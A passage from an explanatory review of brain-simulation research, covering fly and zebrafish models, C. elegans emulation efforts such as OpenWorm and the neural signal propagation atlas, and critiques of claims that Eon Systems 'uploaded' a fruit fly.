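The lobster and fly studies, whose results seem to conflict, differ in how many values were unknown and how much information was available to find them. The simplified pyloric circuit has 31 unknowns (eight ion channel settings in each of its three neurons, plus seven synaptic strengths), and the only evidence about them was one rhythm. The fly model has one unknown for every 62 neurons, and its training task tested the whole network with varied video.

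The fly model could share its parameters so widely because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit across the visual field, 721 times in the model. Most brain regions don't repeat a circuit this regularly. Sharing parameters would also be riskier in the cortex, where Campagnola and colleagues found that synaptic strength varied greatly between connections of the same type.

Sparse wiring helped as well. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and task. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the predicted and true activity had a correlation of 0.85. When 80% existed, the correlation fell to 0.38, because the task left many more connection strengths undetermined. When they also supplied rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at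 every density. A fly's real wiring is far sparser than the 10% case.

The two studies also had different standards of success. Prinz and colleagues asked whether a circuit's rhythm is enough to determine its parameters, and it isn't. Lappalainen and colleagues wanted to predict how neurons respond, and their best models made similar predictions despite having different parameters. A model can therefore be useful even if its parameters differ from the true values, at least under conditions like those it was trained on.

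The approach also requires knowing the circuit's task. Researchers had studied motion detection in flies for decades, so it was an obvious choice. Even so, Lappalainen (2024), in *How a tiny animal helps us improve brain simulations with AI*, recalls that the team started with several visual tasks and more complicated synapses, and succeeded only after simplifying both. Modellers would have to rely on recordings or perturbation for a circuit whose task nobody knows.

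### The effectome

Perturbing a circuit can provide information that neither its wiring nor ordinary recordings contain. In one study, researchers silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and filmed how their courtship changed. They then trained an artificial network to reproduce each change when the matching unit was removed. They used no neural recordings in training, yet *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* reports that the network's units largely matched the responses of all five cell types the researchers later recorded.

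Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose measuring the effects of neurons on each other directly. The effectome is a table of how strongly each neuron affects every other. In its simplest form it is a matrix W in the equation

r(t+1) = W × r(t)

where r(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t. Each entry in W gives the direct effect of one neuron on another a moment later. A connectome shows which entries could be large, but it doesn't give their values.

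Passive recordings can give the wrong values. If neurons X and Y have no connection but share an input that nobody is recording, a standard statistical fit will wrongly indicate that X excites Y, and more data will only reduce the estimated uncertainty around that wrong answer.

Pospisil and colleagues avoid this with a method from statistics called instrumental variables. The experimenter uses optogenetics to drive X with a randomly flickering light. The flicker is unrelated to anything else in the brain, so if Y's activity follows the flicker, the signal must have come through X:

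effect of X on Y = covariance of the light with Y a moment later ÷ covariance of the light with X

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If brighter light raises X's activity by 2 units and Y's by 1 unit a moment later, each unit of X's activity adds 0.5 units to Y's. If X and Y only share a hidden input, the light changes X but not Y, so the estimated effect of X on Y is zero.

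Testing every pair of neurons is impractical, so the connectome serves as a starting guess about which effects are zero, and enough contrary data can overturn it. In simulations, starting from this guess reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. The test favored the method, because the simulated brains' true effects were random variations on the same connectome that supplied the guess.

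To estimate how many neurons an experiment would have to cover, they looked for eigenvectors, which are patterns of activity that keep their shape as the equation runs. Each step multiplies such a pattern by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.9 has 35% of its strength left after ten steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 has almost vanished after three. Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore have the most influence on the brain.

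| Patterns, from most to least influential | Neurons that account for most of each pattern |
|---|---|
| 1st to 10th | About 50 |
| 10th to 100th | About 500 |
| 100th to 1,000th | About 1,500 |

Measuring how 50 neurons affect one another is a realistic experiment. The most influential pattern involves only a few cells, which appear to compare motion seen by the two eyes. Other researchers had already proposed that circuit from the anatomy, so the method can find real circuits without prior knowledge of where they are.

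The whole fly brain would take much more work. Influence declines slowly from one pattern to the next, and the 1,000th eigenvalue is still about a tenth of the largest, so hundreds of separate experiments might be necessary, each on different cells. If the fly's activity has this many dimensions, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result also implies that a small sample of recordings wouldn't be enough for the whole brain. But Pospisil and colleagues assumed that every neuron receives its own random input. Real sights and smells activate many neurons together, so the real activity could have fewer dimensions.

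The full experiment requires recording the voltages of chosen neurons, stimulating each one independently and matching them all to the connectome. Each of these techniques exists, but no one had combined them in a fly when Pospisil and colleagues published their proposal.

A single effectome would also describe the brain in only one state. A spike's effect depends on the receiving neuron's voltage, and neuromodulators can change that effect, so an effectome measured in a resting fly might be wrong for a hungry or courting one. Researchers would have to measure the effectome in several states and find out how it changes between them.

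### Predicting a zebrafish's next half minute

A model that captured how neurons affect each other should be able to predict what a brain will do next. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a standard test of this ability. It uses a two-hour recording of 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish, taken at about one image a second while the fish watched nine kinds of moving or flashing scenes. A program receives either the last 4 images (about four seconds) or the last 256 (about four minutes) and must predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 (about half a minute). Predictions are scored by the average size of their errors.

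Lueckmann and colleagues tried several kinds of forecasting program, none of which used the fish's wiring. Most did better than assuming that each neuron would stay at its recent average. They found it harder to beat a second simple rule, which predicted that each neuron would respond as it had, on average, to the same scene earlier in the recording. When programs were given only four seconds of activity, fewer than half of the runs (53 of 120) beat this rule at the end of the half minute.

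Given four minutes of activity as input, a program that predicted each neuron's activity only from that neuron's past did about as well as programs that could combine information from all the neurons. The first program can't model how neurons affect each other, so a good score isn't evidence that a model has the right mechanism. The best results for short inputs came from a program that worked directly on the three-dimensional video. Errors tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably takes part in learning and memory.

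Even a perfect model would make errors, because some of the fish's activity is random and some depends on things nobody measured, such as neuromodulators or smells. Lueckmann and colleagues don't know how large this unavoidable error is, so it isn't clear how much better any program could do.

ZAPBench was designed with the connectome in mind, though specialists were still proofreading the map of the same fish's wiring when the benchmark came out in March 2025. With a finished map, modellers could let only connected neurons influence each other in a model, then measure whether its predictions improve. They could also identify the sensory neurons and treat their activity as input instead of predicting it.

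An improvement would be good evidence that wiring helps, but a failure would be harder to interpret because a signal can cross many synapses in the 0.9 seconds between images. Much of the cause and effect that a connectome describes would happen too quickly for this recording to show.

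## Why is there still no complete model of a worm with 302 neurons?

There is no complete model of the worm C. elegans mainly because nobody has measured most of the numbers such a model would need. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, and a smartphone could easily supply the roughly 10^9 FLOP/s required. All 302 neurons would need only 9 megabytes of memory, using the highest figure Zanichelli and colleagues give for a mouse neuron.

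Models with all 302 neurons already exist. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* uses one with compartmental neurons and 6,702 synapses. To test it, researchers stimulated a few neurons that take part in a behaviour, such as crawling forward, and checked whether the other neurons in the circuit for that behaviour became active. If most of them did, the model counted as performing the behaviour. This is a very loose test, because a model could pass it without producing signals that would make a body crawl.

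### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, an open collaboration, is the best-known attempt at a full model. Asterisk traces it to a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted on 1 January 2010. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, describe the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology.

The project has two main parts. c302 builds networks of model neurons, ranging from integrate-and-fire units to compartmental cells with ion channels. Sibernetic simulates the worm's soft body moving through fluid or gel. Together they can produce basic locomotion. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the model can't respond to what its body senses. It also can't yet follow a chemical trail, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

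OpenWorm's modellers lacked data from the start. Researchers had made electrical recordings of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the team had to estimate many of the others from related channels in other animals. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) praises the project but concludes that "data was the limiting factor all along".

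OpenWorm is still active. Its roadmap has ten phases, leading from 302 generic neurons to a body of 959 specialised cells. The roadmap lists the first phase, the core simulation, as functional, with 83 issues still to resolve.

### A worm that steers

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues published BAAIWorm in *Nature Computational Science*. It uses some of OpenWorm's cell shapes and body design but adds the missing feedback, so the simulated worm senses its surroundings, moves, and senses the result. The model has 136 compartmental neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and a body with 96 muscles.

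Zhao and colleagues first matched five representative neurons in the model to electrical recordings from real ones, and gave the remaining neurons parameters according to their functional group. Then a program adjusted the connections until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those recorded in real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the correlations were typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

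The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does. When Zhao and colleagues removed the model's synapses or gap junctions, its overall activity changed and it moved forward less well.

This is a real advance on OpenWorm, but it is weak evidence that the model works the way a worm does. Correlations can't show which neuron drives which. The fitting program could also assign synapses effects that contradict what is known about each neuron's transmitters, so some synapses that are excitatory in the worm may be inhibitory in the model. As with the lobster's stomach rhythm, many different circuits could probably produce the same zigzag. And the model includes only 45% of the worm's neurons.

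Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict worms' neural activity without modelling any biology. With recordings from 284 worms, the networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting about two minutes ahead (180 time steps) would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms. These networks don't model what the worm senses or does.

### Activating neurons one at a time

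Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They combined optogenetics with calcium imaging in worms whose neurons were coloured to help identify them. Every 30 seconds, a laser activated one neuron in the head for up to half a second while a microscope recorded the others. The team did this for up to 40 minutes in each of 113 worms, which were awake but held almost still.

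The resulting atlas covers 66% of the possible pairs of neurons in the head. In 1,310 of the 23,433 measured pairs (6%), activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. About 11% of these effects were inhibitory. The 6% and 11% figures are probably too low, because the statistical test was strict and inhibition can be detected only in a neuron that is already active.

A signal can pass through several neurons on its way between two cells, so the atlas can't be compared directly with synapse counts. Randi and colleagues therefore used the connectome to model signals travelling along every route, and compared the model's predictions with their measurements. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The model scored below 0, although pairs with a large predicted response did tend to respond more strongly.

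Randi and colleagues tested whether the model had the right connections but the wrong strengths. They fitted the strength and sign of every known connection to the measurements, without allowing any new connections. The match improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travel outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release neuropeptides and some other neuromodulators. These worms matched the predictions from the wiring diagram somewhat better than normal worms did, as we would expect if normal worms also use signals that the diagram leaves out.

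The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has no direct synapses onto three other types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest routes to them have two or three steps and depend on tiny contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. Yet all three responded strongly to RID in normal worms, and weakly or not at all in the mutants. Randi and colleagues found 53 other pairs of neurons that may communicate entirely outside synapses, with signals that often arrive as fast as synaptic ones.

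The atlas was also more useful than the wiring for predicting what the neurons do when nobody stimulates them. For each connected pair, Randi and colleagues calculated a kernel k, which describes how neuron A's past activity affects neuron B:

B(t) = sum over past delays s of k(s) × A(t − s)

A simulation built from these kernels predicted which neurons would be active together better than the connectome model did.

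The poor match with the wiring may be partly due to the model, which relied on assumed time constants and other guesses. The altered worms also crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 mm per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signals may have been unusual. But the RID result doesn't depend on the model, and neither does the finding that many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no measurable effect.

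### The neuropeptide network

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which neurons could signal to each other with neuropeptides. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and selected 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes in which the receptor responds to the peptide at realistic concentrations. They then used gene activity data to identify which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and counted neuron A as connected to neuron B if A makes a peptide, B makes its receptor and the two neurons are close enough.

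Nobody knows exactly how far the peptides travel, so the map has two versions. In the short-range version, two neurons can be connected only if they have fibres in the same bundle. In the mid-range version, the fibres need only be in the same part of the body.

| Network | Share of possible connections | Approximate number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 2,300 |
| Neuropeptides, short range | 34% | 31,000 |
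| Neuropeptides, mid range | 44% | 40,000 |

Only 4% to 5% of the peptide connections are between neurons that also share a synapse. Two neurons called CAN have no chemical synapses but many peptide connections in both directions.

This removes much of the advantage of sparse wiring, because peptides could add more than ten times as many connections, and a modeller must find the strength of each. Most may have little effect at any given moment, since only 6% of pairs in the atlas showed reliable effects. The map doesn't show when a neuron releases a peptide or what the peptide does to the receiving cell. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no worm simulation included neuropeptides.

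### What nobody has measured

Most of the worm's neurons appear to pass on smoothly varying signals instead of spikes. A modeller therefore needs to know how a synapse's output changes across the whole range of voltages, not just the effect of one spike. Different parts of one worm neuron can also carry different signals. Many whole-brain recordings miss this because their calcium indicator sits in the cell's nucleus and gives one reading for the whole neuron.

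A neuron's neurotransmitter can also be a misleading guide to whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory. The neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide.

Worms also differ from one another more than their reputation suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between genetically identical worms of the same age. Because the wiring maps, gene activity data and recordings come from different animals, a model that combines them may not match any real worm. The model might still behave like a typical worm, but nobody knows how much of the variation matters.

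Recordings are also short. Researchers can usually image one worm for 5 to 15 minutes at a time, and for a few hours in total over its life of about two weeks.

### A plan to measure every neuron

Haspel and 36 other researchers proposed a project to collect the missing data. They want to find each neuron's input-output function, a rule for calculating its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it. Combining these rules and connecting them to a simulated body should produce the worm's behaviour.

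The proposed experiment would work as follows:

1. Researchers breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light, so most worms have one to three such neurons.
2. Fluid channels carry ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope.
3. A flash of light activates the sensitive neurons while the microscope records the whole nervous system at least ten times a second.
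4. Software identifies each neuron by its colours, and other software fits the input-output functions.

Haspel and colleagues estimate that one setup could process about 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 ordered pairs of neurons. They estimate statistically that the minimum is much smaller, at 900,000 seconds of recording, or 900 worms for 1,000 seconds each. This is 250 hours, though the proposal mistakenly gives it as 250 days. It is only a little over three times the atlas's recording time of up to 75 hours, but the new recordings would cover the whole body and not just the head.

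That minimum is probably too optimistic. It comes from simplified models, and Haspel and colleagues say elsewhere in the proposal that the project would need many thousands of hours. Neurons may respond to combined inputs in ways that nobody could predict from testing each input separately. Activating every pair of neurons is feasible, since there are about 45,000 pairs, but there are 4.5 million possible groups of three. Because the worms are paralysed, the experiments also can't show how movement feeds back into the nervous system. The plan leaves out learning because it takes too long to study this way.

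Progress since 2023 has been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget for the project and no dedicated organisation to run it. Two of the proposal's contributors, Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, made the case again in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, where they described the existing datasets as too small for a whole-worm model. Modellers have started to use the atlas. For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of the neurons that control movement. In October 2026, *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* still relied on the 2023 measurements, which suggests that no larger dataset has replaced them.

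### A deep problem or a neglected one?

Some people take the lack of a worm model as a sign that emulating any brain is extremely hard. Forty years with a wiring diagram haven't been enough to model 302 neurons, so modeling the human brain's 86 billion may seem hopeless. The atlas gives this view some support, because the wiring predicted signals poorly even after Randi and colleagues had fitted the connection strengths.

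The other explanation is that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation for any species. Most worm grants fund research on narrow questions, and no single laboratory has all the skills a full model requires. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, called for an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research" to bring the specialists together.

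The figure of 40 years is also misleading, because the necessary tools are much newer than the wiring diagram. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and the colour labels that identify every neuron followed in 2021. Once those tools existed, a team of four produced the atlas.

The failure so far seems to be mostly due to neglect and the late arrival of the necessary tools. But more money might still not produce a complete model, since each new dataset has also revealed something else that a model needs. The proposed experiment would be a good test. If researchers collected the data and their model still couldn't predict how new worms respond to stimulation, there would be a much stronger case that the problem is fundamentally hard.

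Even then, the result might not apply directly to larger brains. The worm's tiny body may be unusually well suited to signalling with drifting peptides, which would take longer to cross a mammal's brain. On the other hand, researchers can find the same 302 neurons in every worm and combine data from thousands of animals, which they can't do with individual neurons in a mouse or a person.

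## What have simulations of the fruit fly brain shown?

Simulations of the fruit fly brain have predicted which cells take part in a few simple reflexes, using only the brain's wiring and very crude assumptions about neurons, but they haven't reproduced a fly. Several popular videos from 2026 seem to show a simulated fly brain walking, eating or playing video games, but other software supplies most of the skill in them.

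### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, described the best-tested model of the whole brain. It contains 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. All of them are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same parameters, which rest at −52 mV and spike at −45 mV. The strength of a connection comes almost directly from the map:

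weight = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 for an excitatory neuron and −1 for an inhibitory one. Shiu and colleagues counted a neuron as inhibitory if software had predicted from the microscope images that most of its synapses release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

The researchers fitted only one parameter, the constant of 0.275 mV. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make one feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The other parameters came from earlier experiments and models.

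A spike takes 1.8 ms to reach the next cell, where the program adds the connection's weight to an input variable, g. This input fades quickly, and while it lasts it pulls the voltage V away from rest. With times in milliseconds and voltages in millivolts:

dg/dt = −g / 5

dV/dt = (g − (V + 52)) / 20

Because g fades faster than V responds, one spike changes V by at most about 16% of the weight. A spike arriving through a single synapse raises V by 0.04 mV, so one spike would have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. If the sending cell fires 100 times a second, about 51 synapses would be enough to bring the average voltage up to the threshold.

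No neuron in the model fires without input. In each experiment, the modellers make chosen sensory neurons fire at random times, simulate one second of activity 30 times, and see which other neurons respond. Each simulated second takes about five minutes on one processor thread.

### Taste and touch

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This comparison slightly favours the real wiring, because they had tuned their constant to make this response strong. But the model also correctly identified all ten cell types already known to respond to sugar and to trigger feeding, which tuning one number couldn't have achieved.

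The largest test covered 106 cell types in the fly's feeding region. Shiu and colleagues activated each type in the model, then used light to activate the same cells in living flies and watched the proboscis.

| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. Predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%, because most of the types don't cause the proboscis to extend. A better sign is that 10 of the model's 11 predictions of extension were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do cause it.

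Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% agreed with experiments. Without the 106-type screen, the figure was 84%.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to weak salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, and they did the same in living flies. The model also correctly predicted that bitter-sensing neurons suppress feeding more strongly than Ir94e neurons do. In experiments, activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped flies from extending the proboscis even to very strong sugar, while activating Ir94e neurons did not.

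The second test involved touch. Dust on a fly's antennae activates touch-sensitive neurons there, and the fly cleans itself. The model identified the four cell types known to link these neurons to grooming. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons, JO-CE, would strongly activate one of those types and that another group, JO-F, would not, even though they have similar numbers of synapses onto it (103 and 78). Calcium imaging in living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal from JO-F, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

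### Where the model fails

The model's errors have understandable causes. One feeding cell type, Phantom, probably works by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses feeding. In the model that second cell is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect. Another type, Usnea, is essential for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted neuropeptide production in Usnea, feeding fell just as it did when they silenced the cell, so Usnea probably signals through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

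The model also leaves out gap junctions, dendrites, hunger and learning. Shiu and colleagues don't trust its absolute firing rates and rely only on broad differences between conditions. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, calls this kind of simulation "a twin of the wiring, run under assumed dynamics in a single state".

Raising or lowering the fitted constant by 30% reduced accuracy only from 91% to 85–88%. The assumption about glutamate matters much more. Glutamate excites some fly cells and inhibits others, and nobody can yet tell which from the images. When Shiu and colleagues treated it as excitatory everywhere, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the share of false alarms in the 106-type screen rose from 1% to 16%.

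These results support using the model to find the cells behind a reflex. They show much less about behaviour that unfolds over time, because most of the tests measured only whether a neuron responds or a movement happens.

### Eon's virtual fly

In early March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and begins to eat, while dots representing a fly brain flicker beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

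Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected the Shiu model to the fly vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues and to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons. The software then reads a few of the neurons that carry signals out of the brain. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, two others steer, MN9 triggers feeding, and another group triggers grooming. The body moves for 15 ms, its senses update, and the cycle repeats.

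| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | Measured in a real fly |
| Strength of each synapse | Shiu and colleagues' single constant |
| How strongly events activate sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| How outgoing neurons control speed and turning | Set by hand |
| Leg movements in walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, with little effect on behaviour |

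The brain model therefore does something like steering a car. In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated steps. Eon's simulated fly has none of these, and it uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from the brain to the cord. Eon Systems acknowledges these limitations and describes the visual neurons' activity as somewhat "decorative".

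Publicity for the virtual fly was less careful about accuracy. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the earlier brain model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in an announcement reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. That figure matches the screen of 106 cell types, which tested a single movement. M2's *Flies In The Machine*, an interview with Wissner-Gross, attributes "91% behavior accuracy" to the virtual fly itself, but 91% is the share of correct predictions from the earlier model, which had no body. Eon hasn't published any measurement of how closely its virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's.

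*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) points out that a short script could replace the whole brain model. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The body's controllers would still produce the movements, and the video would look much the same. The essay accepts that joining the brain and body models was useful engineering, and objects mainly to the word "upload". Andregg has replied that there are different levels of uploading. Shiu told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "embodied model" might be a better name.

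Even apart from its lack of a body, the Shiu model doesn't meet the criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" described earlier. It includes 127,400 neurons, about 91% of those in the fly's brain, but the stricter edition of the criteria requires 95%. Its neurons are also identical, so they can't represent the diversity of cell types.

Eon released the video and the technical account, but no scientific paper and no code for connecting the brain to the body. A hobbyist tried to rebuild the demonstration using publicly available brain code and NeuroMechFly, and described the results in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* (2026). After about three days, the simulated fly could shuffle forwards for five seconds. The hobbyist first thought it was choosing to approach sugar, but later realised that the code was directly stimulating P9, a neuron that makes flies walk forwards. Trying to make the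 fly groom itself only made its legs flail wildly. The attempt shows how much depends on the unpublished connections between brain and body, though one amateur's failure isn't strong evidence against Eon's result.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, four researchers at the University of Washington replied with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to the body of a fly and got the body to walk.

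The model works in three stages:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors that report the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing. The program mixes these signals at random and sends them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else.
2. The signals pass through the worm's 302 neurons. The connection strengths come from synapse counts and transmitters, and training never changes them.
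3. An artificial neural network, called the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at 42 points on the fly's six legs.

Brunton and colleagues trained only the decoder. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the model's legs followed the recorded movements of real walking flies. The trained model had realistic joint angles and coordinated its legs properly.

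Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for fly walking. The explanation is an old technique called reservoir computing. If s(t) stands for the body's sensory signals and h(t) for the activity of the worm's neurons, the model is roughly

h(t) = F(h(t−1), s(t))

leg forces = D(h(t))

where F is the fixed worm network and D is the trained decoder. Each neuron in h(t) carries a different mixture of recent sensory signals. With enough different mixtures, the decoder can learn to combine them into almost any regular pattern. The network only has to supply variety, and many different networks can do that.

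The walking is therefore no evidence that the brain model is right. It would be evidence only if a wrong one were less likely to produce it, but here the simulated fly walked realistically with a brain from the wrong animal, connected to the wrong senses. If a simulation with a real fly connectome and a similar decoder produced the same walking, we would learn almost nothing about whether the connectome was working as it does in a fly. Brunton and colleagues add that training the connections inside the brain model as well would make the problem worse.

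The sphinx works differently from Eon's method, though people often treat it as a refutation of that method. Eon Systems set the links between brain and body by hand and used walking controllers that other researchers had already trained, whereas the sphinx's decoder was trained from scratch. In both, the ability to walk comes from outside the brain model.

eLife published *The digital sphinx* in August with three reviews and called the evidence for its basic claim solid, but the reviewers still had reservations. Brunton and colleagues say a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, but they didn't try one. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a real biological rhythm that the decoder adapted to legs. One of them suspected that the trick would be harder with non-rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.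 Another reviewer argued that the warning should cover every trained model with many parameters, including more respectable academic ones.

These criticisms are fair, but they mostly concern how far the result generalises. Even if the worm supplied a useful rhythm, nobody could have learned from the finished model how a fly produces its own.

### Flies that play video games

The first full map of a male fly's nervous system was published in September 2026. Within days, people on X were posting videos of fly brains that supposedly played *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, drove a robot or traded cryptocurrency. The map encouraged these demonstrations because it includes the nerve cord, so a programmer could in principle follow signals from the senses to the neurons that drive the muscles.

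Mineault looked for the code behind these projects and found that most of them don't complete that path. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said it had trained heavily on one song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw, which means it had mostly memorised a sequence of movements. In other projects, programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or adjusted the connectome's own weights until the program played well. Mineault thinks "the connectome is beside the point" in such cases, and that getting a full loop to work through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

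Mineault also welcomed the public interest and thought some real science might come out of it. The code for some demonstrations wasn't available, so one of them may have worked better than these examples.

### A rhythm nobody trained

Brunton and Tuthill, who helped create the sphinx, had already used fly wiring more informatively. With Pugliese, Chou and others, they simulated the nerve cord to find out what makes a fly's legs move rhythmically (*Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, 2025). A central pattern generator is a circuit that produces a rhythm even when its input is steady. Biologists knew that such circuits drive walking, but they hadn't identified the cells and connections of one in any animal.

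One at a time, the team activated the neurons that descend from the brain and watched the leg motor neurons. Most produced no rhythm. The strongest rhythm came from DNg100, a neuron that biologists already knew makes flies walk forwards. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, the rhythm appeared without training. The researchers tried many plausible combinations of electrical properties for the neurons, and a large majority gave similar results.

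Pugliese and colleagues then removed neurons from the simulation until a minimal circuit of three remained, including one inhibitory neuron. Such small circuits can oscillate because excitation builds up, triggers inhibition that shuts it down, and builds up again once the inhibition fades.

Although this simulated fly doesn't walk, it is much better evidence about biology than the sphinx, because nobody adjusted it to produce a rhythm and it identified a known walking neuron from among many candidates. It also makes a testable prediction. If the three neurons generate the rhythm, silencing them in a living fly should disrupt its walking, unless other circuits can take over.

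### Training a controller on the wiring

Engineers can also use a connectome as the starting point for a trained controller. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* with a system called FlyGM. It passes signals along the connections in the FlyWire map, and the weights of those connections stay fixed. Training adjusts a rule that all neurons share, a few extra numbers for each neuron, and the networks that bring information in and send commands out. FlyGM learned to walk, turn and fly, first by imitating an existing controller and then by improving through reinforcement learning.

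Unlike most of the public demonstrations, this study included proper comparisons. Jin and colleagues trained three other controllers in the same way. One used the fly's wiring with the connections shuffled but the same number at each neuron, one used a completely random network of the same size, and one was an ordinary artificial neural network. The table gives the average error in the body's direction, in degrees.

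| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Gentle turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled wiring | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The network with the real wiring was best at everything and learned fastest. The random network could walk in a roughly straight line but lost control completely in sharp turns. This suggests that the claim that a random network could have replaced the worm in the sphinx may be true for steady walking and false for harder tasks, though the two systems are too different to be sure.

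The result doesn't show that FlyGM uses the wiring as a fly does. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory. The two models therefore assign opposite effects to glutamate neurons, which make up about 24% of the neurons in the fly's brain. In the untrained model, changing this assumption abolished the effect of bitter taste. FlyGM walks well even with glutamate treated as excitatory, and a version that ignored synapse counts and whether connections were excitatory or inhibitory still beat the three alternatives, so training evidently makes up for such errors.

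FlyGM's sensory input is also unrealistic. The model compresses all of this input into a short list of numbers and gives the same list to every sensory neuron, so a taste neuron receives the same signal as a touch neuron. The input also includes the path the model should follow, which a real fly doesn't receive.

The advantage of the real wiring could come from a general feature such as symmetry. A fly's brain and body are both symmetrical, and shuffling the connections destroys the brain's symmetry. A network with the right broad layout might do equally well without matching the fly's circuits in detail. That would be useful to engineers, but it wouldn't make FlyGM a model of how flies walk.

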